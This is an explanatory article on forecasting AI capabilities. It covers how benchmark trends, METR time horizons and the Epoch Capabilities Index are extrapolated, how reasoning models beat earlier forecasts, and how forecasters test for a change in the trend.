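# Revising AI capability forecasts when a new class of model beats the trend

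## What is an AI capability forecast, and what can a new class of model change in it?

An AI capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do at some future date. Most forecasts start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. For example, a model might have to fix several hundred software bugs so that automatic tests pass. Forecasters collect the scores of past models, find a trend in them and extend it. They usually use only frontier models, those among the most capable when released, because new abilities, whether useful or dangerous, tend to appear in them first.

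A forecaster can choose a date and predict the score, or choose a score and predict the date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did both in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted that by January 2026 frontier models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming faults, in a plain harness, and 87% in the best-tuned ones. They also calculated a range of dates on which models might reach 90%. A harness is the software around a model in a test, which provides its tools and memory and sets its number of attempts. The choice of harness can greatly change the score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the researchers' own simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

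Forecasters often present such results in a forecast table, which lists benchmark scores to date next to extrapolated scores or dates for future models. A row for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, would list the scores of models up to early 2025, followed by the 55% (in a plain harness) and 66% (in a well-tuned one) that Pimpale and colleagues calculated for January 2026. Measured and calculated numbers look alike, so readers can easily forget that the calculated ones depend on an assumption.

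A forecast that extends a past trend assumes that future models will improve by the same means as past ones, or if not, at the same rate. Pimpale and colleagues use a model's release date as a proxy for two causes of progress, better algorithms and growing training compute (the computation a developer uses to build a model). The proxy works while those causes keep producing about the same gain each year. If developers find another way to raise scores, the old data contain no examples of it. A forecast based only on training compute is even more vulnerable, because a model that improves some other way will score above the trend line, however regular the trend was. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not account for the newest technique of the time, using more computation per answer, and that their forecast might therefore be too conservative.

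To backtest a forecasting method, a forecaster gives it only the data up to some past date and compares its prediction with what followed. Pimpale and colleagues backtested their method on 38 models. But a method can pass every backtest on models that share one recipe and still fail on the first models that use a different one.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence also largely assume that current trends will continue. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and staff checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define such intelligence as systems that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above. They cover expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power and trend extrapolation, and they say their analysis largely assumes that investment,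 scaling and improvement will continue on their present course. They cite Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compares available computing power with estimates of the brain's and gave a median arrival date of around 2050. Algorithms and computing power then improved faster than the model assumed, and a later analysis with updated trends gave a date of about 2030.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, when people widely use it, and when the economy visibly changes. A capability forecast predicts the first of these. It doesn't predict uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or a company's work, which can lag behind capability. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector.

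### Reasoning models

A model class is a group of models that are built or run in the same new way. Reasoning models were the class that beat the forecasts of the mid-2020s. They are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering.

Developers built earlier chatbots by training a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then using human ratings to make its answers more useful. These chatbots could write out intermediate steps if a user asked, but an early mistake usually made the later steps wrong too.

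To make a reasoning model, developers start with such a language model and give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or programs with automatic tests. The model writes out its working and an answer. When the answer is right, the training algorithm adjusts the model to make similar working more likely, and this repeats over many problems. Nobody has to grade the individual steps. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the first of these models, the training improved the model's ability to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when an attempt was failing.

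Longer working also takes more inference compute, the computation a model uses each time someone runs it. OpenAI reported that the accuracy of its model o1 on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further step in accuracy takes a multiple of the computation that the last one took. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 exam. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A single score for such a model in a forecast table therefore depends on an unstated choice of how much computation to allow per answer.

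The gains were also very uneven across benchmarks. OpenAI's own results compare GPT-4o, its leading model without long working, with o1-preview, the early version that it released on 12 September 2024, and with the fuller o1:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
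| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (multiple choice across many subjects) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The trend in AIME scores broke, but there was almost no break on MMLU, partly because GPT-4o already scored so high. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart, and OpenAI said that two older mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, were already saturated. Human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks, so the improvement did not extend to everything people want from a chatbot.

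OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose weights anyone could download, in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an optional mode for long reasoning, in February. By then OpenAI had published early scores for its next reasoning model, o3, which it released on 16 April 2025. In the release post, OpenAI (2025) said it had increased both training compute and the amount of reasoning per answer by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. It had also trained o3 to use tools, including web search and a programming environment, while reasoning. The step from o1 to o3 therefore combined more of the same technique with something new, which makes it hard to extrapolate a trend from the two models. OpenAI also announced in the post that it was merging its reasoning models with its conventional GPT series. After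 such a merger, a forecaster can no longer fit separate trends to reasoning models and conventional ones.

### Time horizons and capability indices

Single benchmarks saturate within a few years, so forecasters who want a longer record use broader measures. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Researchers at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. The measure describes the difficulty of the work, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it does not describe how long a model runs. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in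 software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rough horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

The other measure is a capability index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, and one of its uses is detecting changes in the pace of progress. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so Epoch AI advises readers to look only at differences between models and changes in the slope of the trend. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

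"Points a year" is a less solid measure than it sounds. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing of the scale comes from modelling assumptions, as it does in IQ tests, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. An index can show that model scores climbed faster on its scale, but whether "capability" in some deeper sense also did is a separate question.

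### A jump or a faster climb

A new class of model can cause a level shift, which is a one-off jump in the score, or a slope change, which is a lasting change in the pace of progress. Suppose the best score on an invented index rises by 8 points a year, and a milestone is 40 points above today's best score. At that pace, the milestone is 40/8 = 5 years away. If a new class of model brings a one-off jump of 8 points and progress then continues at the old pace, 32 points remain and the wait falls to 4 years. If there is no jump but the pace rises to 15 points a year, the wait falls to 40/15, or about 2.7 years.

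For a gap of *G* points, an old rate *r*, a jump *J* and a new rate *s*, the wait is *G*/*r* on the old trend, (*G* − *J*)/*r* after a level shift and *G*/*s* after a slope change. A level shift therefore brings every milestone beyond the jump forward by *J*/*r* years, which is one year here. A slope change shortens the wait by a fixed proportion, here 47%. A milestone 80 points away would take 10 years on the old trend, 9 after the jump and 5.3 at the faster pace. The jump gives the earlier date only for milestones less than about 17 points away, so level shifts matter most when planning for next year's models and slope changes matter more when planning for the 2030s.

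The trouble is that the two look much the same at first. With the same invented numbers, the best score would have gained:

| Time since the change | Old trend | Jump of 8, then 8 a year | 15 a year, no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 1 year | 8 | 16 | 15 |
| 2 years | 16 | 24 | 30 |
| *Years needed to gain 40 points* | *5* | *4* | *2.7* |

After a year the paths are one point apart, but the forecasts based on them differ by 16 months. The gap is wider at six months, but forecasters can seldom use it because frontier models come out at irregular intervals, nobody knows exactly when the change began, and every score has a margin of error. A new class can also bring both a jump and a faster pace. An early result far above the line would then show the jump but not how fast progress has become.

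Forecasters faced this problem with reasoning models. Epoch AI later scored o1-preview at 135.2, with an uncertainty range of 129.7 to 139.7, which is wider than the whole jump in the invented example. Six weeks after o1-preview, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model without the new training. It scores 134.1, so the first reasoning model barely stood out from its contemporaries on this index. The full o1 reached 142.3 in December and o3 reached 146.8 the following April. With more than a year of further models, Epoch AI could estimate the acceleration at about 90%, starting in 2024.

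Time horizons can be even noisier. Lee points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are nearly four doublings apart, or more than two years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concedes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the rate of improvement otherwise unchanged. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which most forecasters don't have, rule this out.

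## How are benchmark results turned into a forecast, and how did the methods fare when reasoning models came?

Because a benchmark score cannot pass 100%, forecasters usually convert scores into a quantity that can keep growing, extend a straight line through that quantity, and convert the result back into a score. The four methods in common use differ mainly in which quantity they use. A new class of model can make such a forecast wrong by improving faster than earlier models did, or by changing how the quantity converts into scores. For example, it may score higher in mathematics than its general ability would suggest.

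### An S-curve for a single benchmark

Scores on a hard new benchmark usually stay near zero for a while, climb quickly through the middle and level off near the top. The logistic function has the same S shape:

σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

It turns any number *z* into a value between 0 and 1. To make a forecast, the forecaster replaces *z* with a straight line:

*y* = σ(*ax* + *b*)

Here *y* is the benchmark score, *x* is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants the forecaster estimates from past models. Pimpale and colleagues first keep only the models that scored at least as high as every earlier model (or, when *x* is based on compute, every model trained with less compute). They then find the *a* and *b* that best fit those models and use the formula to calculate the score for a future date or amount of compute.

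The formula assumes that future models' odds of solving a problem, meaning the number of successes per failure, grow by the same factor every year. If the odds quadruple each year, the best score on a benchmark would rise from 20% this year (one success for every four failures) to 50% next year, 80% the year after and 94% the year after that. The yearly gains are 30, 30 and 14 percentage points, but the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each year.

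David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) is the standard study of forecasts based on training compute. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Owen found that a logistic curve most accurately related a model's scale to its score. Pimpale and colleagues report that Owen could predict aggregate performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

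Raw compute is a poor guide to some models, because developers often train a small model on more data than would be optimal to make it cheap to run. Owen therefore used, for each model, the smallest amount of compute that would have produced an equally good predictor of text under a published scaling law.

Forecasts are less reliable when scores are near either end of the curve. Suppose a benchmark has 50 questions and the odds of a correct answer quadruple each year. If the best model answers two questions correctly instead of one, its score rises from 2% to 4%, and the whole forecast moves forward by half a year. A rise from 50% to 52% moves it by three weeks. A lucky guess on a very hard benchmark can therefore look like months of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, repeat Owen's warning that prediction is especially hard before scores reach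 the steep part of the curve. They add that the floor is often above zero, since random guessing earns 25% on questions with four options, and that faulty questions can put the ceiling below 100%.

Forecasters often have to guess a benchmark's maximum score. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems, scores the starting code at 0 and human expert performance at 1, but a very good solution can score well above 1. Pimpale and colleagues set the maximum at 1.67. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* uses 1.82, the average of the maxima for the individual tasks.

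Some forecasters may have overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified because they assumed too high a ceiling. In a survey about progress in 2025, some participants predicted scores of around 90%, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. Epoch AI found that 13% of the problems had never been solved by any model it had run on the benchmark. It doubted that faulty questions were the reason, because analyses at the time put the error rate at only 5 to 10%. If those problems remain unsolved, scores can't exceed 87%, but a forecast curve with a ceiling of 100% will still eventually reach 90%.

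The S shape is also less well supported than its popularity suggests. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve in their model with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the model predicted unseen scores about as well. The two shapes differ most near the ends, where forecasters have the least data.

Before reasoning models, the method was usable but imprecise. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, S-curves missed the scores of later frontier models by about 12 percentage points on average, whether they used release dates or training compute. (The average here is the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.)

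Reasoning models then scored far above some of these curves and only slightly above others. In OpenAI's results, o1's odds of solving an AIME problem were about 28 times GPT-4o's. Its odds of answering correctly were 3.3 times as high on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and only 1.3 times as high on MMLU. A forecaster with a good S-curve for each benchmark would have needed three very different corrections, and nothing in the older scores showed how large each should be.

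The compute version had a further problem, because its *x* leaves out most of what distinguishes reasoning models from their predecessors. Pimpale and colleagues counted only the compute used in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They left out later reinforcement learning and all inference compute. The formula can give only one score for each amount of training compute, but o1's score on AIME rose with the same training compute when OpenAI allowed more attempts.

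### Predicting general ability first

A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. Two-step methods therefore first predict a general ability score and then convert it into a score on the benchmark of interest.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed the most general version in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the weighted averages of the scores that best capture the differences between models. The first average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%.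 The first was close to overall ability, the second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

Two equations connect these ability scores to the quantities a forecaster cares about:

log-odds of an error on the target benchmark = *β* · *S* + *α*

*S* = *θ*(family) × log(training compute) + *ν*(family)

*S* is the model's short list of ability scores. The first equation is the same for every model. The constants *θ* and *ν* in the second are specific to each model family and describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. The method therefore assumes that families differ only in this efficiency. Within each family, the main ability score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

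This arrangement provides more data for fitting the curve. A single family usually has three to five sizes, too few for a trustworthy curve, but the first equation can use data from nearly a hundred models at once. Ruan and colleagues used this method to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools) from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also registered their fitted formulas in advance so that others could check them against later models.

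Pimpale and colleagues object that this method falls short for forecasting next year's frontier, because nobody knows how efficient a model family will be before it exists, and a forecaster has to wait to test its first models. Using an existing family's constants instead leaves out algorithmic progress between families, so the forecast comes out too low.

Pimpale and colleagues avoided the problem by predicting general ability from the calendar:

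*z* = *cx* + *d*, and then *y* = σ(*ez* + *f*)

As before, *x* is the release date and *y* the benchmark score. The ability score *z* is either the first principal component or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Elo rating summarizes a model's wins and losses as a single number. The researchers fitted the first equation to frontier models only. They fitted the second to all models because they assumed that ability and benchmark scores are related in the same way at every level.

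Substituting the first equation into the second gives *y* = σ(*ecx* + *ed* + *f*), which is also an S-curve in time. The two-step method thus assumes, like the one-step method, that the odds grow by a constant factor each year. Its advantage is that it can estimate the constants from more data, because many models that nobody has run on the target benchmark have ratings that help estimate the slope of the first line.

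To see whether this helps, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The average errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

| Ability score in between | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
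| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The intermediate step reduced the error in three of four cases and made it much worse in the fourth. The differences between the better methods are small and based on few models. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The researchers used release dates and Arena ratings, the second-best combination, for their real forecast because almost every frontier model has a public Arena rating.

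That choice carries a risk with a new class of model. The ratings measure what users like, and raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for only some kinds of task. If a new kind of training improves a model's coding more than its popularity, the second equation will predict too low a coding score, even if the rating forecast is exactly right.

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecast in February 2025, five months after o1-preview. Their warning that it might prove too low covered even the figures for well-tuned harnesses. The best reported scores at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI lists them, allow a check:

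| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, plain harness | Forecast for January 2026, best harness | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.13 |

For the first two benchmarks, only the best-harness column is a fair comparison, because record scores generally come from tuned harnesses. The forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. It predicted that Cybench would reach 90% around December 2026, which implies passing 82% around the middle of that year. The actual score reached 82% about six months before that.

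On RE-Bench, the researchers expected models to match human experts around December 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so at least a year sooner, with a score of 1.13, but that score covers only five of the seven tasks, and some of the difference may be due to a better harness than the one behind the forecast. The date fell within the researchers' 95% range, but that range spanned almost eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033, so the date could easily fall inside it.

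So two of the three forecasts erred in the direction of the warning. Harnesses may explain the exception. By early 2025, programmers had put a lot of work into harnesses for SWE-bench Verified, and the best public one nearly doubled the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A trend line through those record scores reflects both better models and a burst of harness improvement that could not continue for long. Cybench harnesses had received much less work, as the researchers noted, so its record scores had more room to rise. With only three benchmarks, this explanation is little more than a guess.

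### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon replaces the benchmark score with a length of time, which has no ceiling. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, supplied 97 of them, and seven were the RE-Bench problems, at eight hours each. The researchers added the other 66, single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds, so that the scale would cover models from before 2023. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies.

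The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they worked on the tasks. These people made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Twelve frontier models, from GPT-2 to o3, attempted each task about eight times. Every run counted as a success or a failure, and where a task had a graded score, the researchers based the pass mark on human performance.

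For each model, the researchers fitted another logistic curve:

probability of success = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task for a human, and *h* and *β* are constants for the model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. A model with o3's 50% horizon of 110 minutes, and an 80% horizon one fifth as long, would complete 80% of 22-minute tasks. According to the formula, it would also complete about 35% of 220-minute tasks and 12% of 18-hour tasks. A model can therefore do some tasks far beyond its horizon and still fail at many short ones.

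The final step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of *h* against release date and extend it. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. The endpoints are consistent with this, since the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, almost 12 doublings in a little over six years. From the extended line, METR's researchers expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

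They trust the slope more than any single horizon. If the tasks in the collection are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the slope hardly changes. Even a tenfold error in all the horizons would shift the forecast dates by only 3.3 doubling times, or less than two years.

An error that differs between short and long tasks would distort the forecast more, because it changes the slope of the trend line. METR's researchers may have found such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using estimates of how long each fix would take a programmer who knows the code. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The researchers suspect that the estimates were too short for the easier fixes. The human time for a task also depends heavily on who does it. In another test, outside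 contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems.

The forecast depends on the doubling time staying constant but not on why horizons grow, so it is less fragile than a forecast based on training compute. The trend had already held for six years through several changes of method, including the move from models that only predicted text to chatbots trained on human ratings. A new technique won't break the trend as long as techniques of similar value keep arriving at the usual rate.

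Even so, by April 2025 the reasoning model o3 was above the long-run trend line by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006), and METR's researchers suggested that the trend since 2024 might be faster. The researchers also compared failed runs by o1, another reasoning model, with failed runs by an older version of GPT-4. GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. o1 gave up too early more often (16 cases against 8), though its failures were on harder tasks. Noticing and correcting mistakes should matter most on long tasks, which offer more chances to go wrong.

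Starting from o3 and doubling every 207 days, the original forecast gives a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 5 hours for a frontier model in February 2026. Lee reports estimates of roughly 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so GPT-5 was close to the forecast and Opus 4.6 was about nine months ahead of it. Starting from o3 favors the old trend, because o3 was already above it. The comparison is also rough, because METR had revised its tasks in the meantime and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 begins at 5 hours, which matches the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a firmer answer by using the whole series, and finds that growth in METR's horizons became 40% faster from October 2024.

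### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's researchers needed more than 2,500 hours of skilled people's work to find out how difficult their tasks were. Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated difficulty from the models' own scores instead. Theirs is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its equation is close to METR's:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

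*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark has its own slope, *α*, which is high if its questions are similarly difficult, because scores then rise from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability.

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes all have to be estimated from benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, after excluding models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts all the scores, and adjusts these numbers to make the squared errors as small as it can, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared, because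 other models were tested on both benchmarks.

Many sets of numbers would fit equally well, since adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The researchers therefore fixed one benchmark, a common-sense language test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them predicted scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

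The fit doesn't use release dates, yet the capabilities of frontier models rise roughly in a straight line over time. They gain 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and this slope hardly changed when the researchers dropped benchmarks at random. Extending the line gives a forecast of about 4.4 units by October 2028. The researchers can also convert units into METR's time horizons, because the two measures rise together. A model with capability *C* has a horizon of about exp(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes, so a year's gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon seven to eight times as long.

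This method assumes that a single number can describe a future model. That holds well enough on average, but developers specialise. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their capability scores implied, and worse on GeoBench, which tests recognising places in pictures. The difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are also unreliable, because nearly all models score close to zero on them, and the researchers think these estimates are probably too high.

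The straight-line forecast also leaves out what drives the trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stopped growing, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. If that is right, a slowdown in compute spending could remove nearly half of the yearly gain.

The researchers tested how the method copes with a new class of model by running a backtest designed to be as hard as possible. They cut off the data in autumn 2024 (the paper mentions both September and October), just as reasoning models arrived, and extended the existing trend by a year. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cut-off was a reasoning model, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The forecast was too low, an error the researchers call slight and attribute to the rapid spread of reasoning models.

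They describe the size of the miss only in words, but their other results put a rough limit on it. When they allowed the trend to bend once, the best fit had frontier capability rising by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and 0.689 units a year afterwards. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the frontier actually rose by 0.84 units. A forecast based on the older slope would have predicted a rise of 0.40 units over those 14 months. It would have been 0.44 units too low, more than a year of progress at the old pace. On METR's measure, the actual time horizon would have been about five times as long as the forecast.

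The backtest probably missed by less than that, because its data included a few months of the faster period. Still, the error was large for someone who had to decide in September 2024 which precautions the models of late 2025 would need. It is fair to call it "slight" only on a chart that covers several years.

The bend dates to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, which makes it harder to attribute to reasoning models. Either something else had already sped up progress, or the data are too sparse to date the change properly. Epoch AI's later work supports a link with reasoning models. It finds that the frontier on its rescaled index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that separate lines for the two kinds of model predicted later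 results better than a single line did, both on the index and on METR's time horizons.

The bend also affects the forecast for 2028. The slope of 0.55 units a year is an average over a slow period and a fast one. Over three years it adds 1.65 units, while the faster slope of 0.689 adds 2.07. By the researchers' conversion, the faster slope makes the forecast time horizon almost five times as long.

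## How can a forecaster tell that the trend has changed?

Before extending a trend, a forecaster has to decide how far back to start it. If progress sped up in 2024, including older models makes the line too flat. If it didn't, leaving them out throws away most of the data.

The choice of start date for a trend can move a forecast by more than a year. In January 2026, METR re-estimated its time horizons on 228 tasks instead of 170 and found that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. The longest horizon in the update was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025.

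Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is 10,020 minutes, about 31 times Opus 4.5's horizon. Five doublings would multiply the horizon by 32, so reaching one month would take slightly fewer (4.97).

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Wait from November 2025 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 977 days | July 2028 |
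| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |

The first and last dates are almost 18 months apart, although both use the same starting horizon and method. METR's confidence interval for the middle doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives dates between May 2027 and February 2028. The other two forecasts fall outside that range, so the reported margin of error doesn't cover the uncertainty about which period to use. Uncertainty about the starting horizon matters less. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which moves the February 2027 date by about three months either way.

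### Does a bend fit better than chance would explain?

Comparing how closely the lines fit won't settle the matter, because a line that is allowed to bend always fits at least as well as a straight one. The forecaster needs to know whether the improvement is larger than the extra freedom would produce anyway. A common test is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a curve fitted by least squares it is, up to a constant,

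BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of data points, *k* is the number of constants in the curve, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the curve. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with every added constant. The forecaster chooses the curve with the lower total.

Epoch AI applied this test to its capability index, which it extended back to December 2021 for the purpose. Of the 149 models, 17 had the highest score to date when they came out. The researchers fitted a straight line to those 17 and compared it with a bent one:

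*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* · max(0, *t* − *τ*)

The fitted line has slope *b* before the date *τ* and *b* + *c* afterwards, and its two parts meet at *τ*. A program tried 5,000 values of *τ* and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest total squared error. At that date the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The new slope is 1.85 times the old one, which Epoch AI reports as an acceleration of about 90%. The same method produced the estimate of a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024.

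The bent line has two more constants than the straight one. With 17 points, each adds ln 17, or 2.8, to the BIC, so the bend has to reduce the squared errors by at least 28% to lower the BIC. It reduced them by about 40%, so the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the scores are 5.7 times as probable under a bent trend as under a straight one.

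How convincing this evidence is depends on what the forecaster already believed. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies the BIC to METR's data and also favours a bend. A commenter objects that the BIC's penalty is somewhat arbitrary and suggests starting from explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line. On the index alone, a Bayes factor of 5.7 would turn those odds into 1.4 to 1 in favour of a bend, a probability of 59%.

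The size and date of the bend are even less certain. When Epoch AI resampled its data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line had a better BIC than the straight one in about 80% of the resampled sets. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023, which affect how slow the earlier pace looks, are highly uncertain.

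### Which curve predicts the next models?

A curve can fit old data well and still predict badly. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves by how well they predicted models that they had not been fitted to. It used four measures of capability:

- its own capability index, from March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index, which combines results on individual questions from several benchmarks;
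- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code with only five attempts and no external tools.

In the formulas below, *y* is the measure, *t* is the number of years since the first model, and the other letters are constants to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | *y* = *a*₁ + *b*₁*t* for conventional models, *y* = *a*₂ + *b*₂*t* for reasoning models | A separate constant pace for each class, with a possible jump between them |
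| Single breakpoint | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* · max(0, *t* − *τ*), or the global line if its BIC is lower | Changes once, without a jump |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on *p* |
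| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

For the time horizon, which enters as a logarithm, the exponential curve means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

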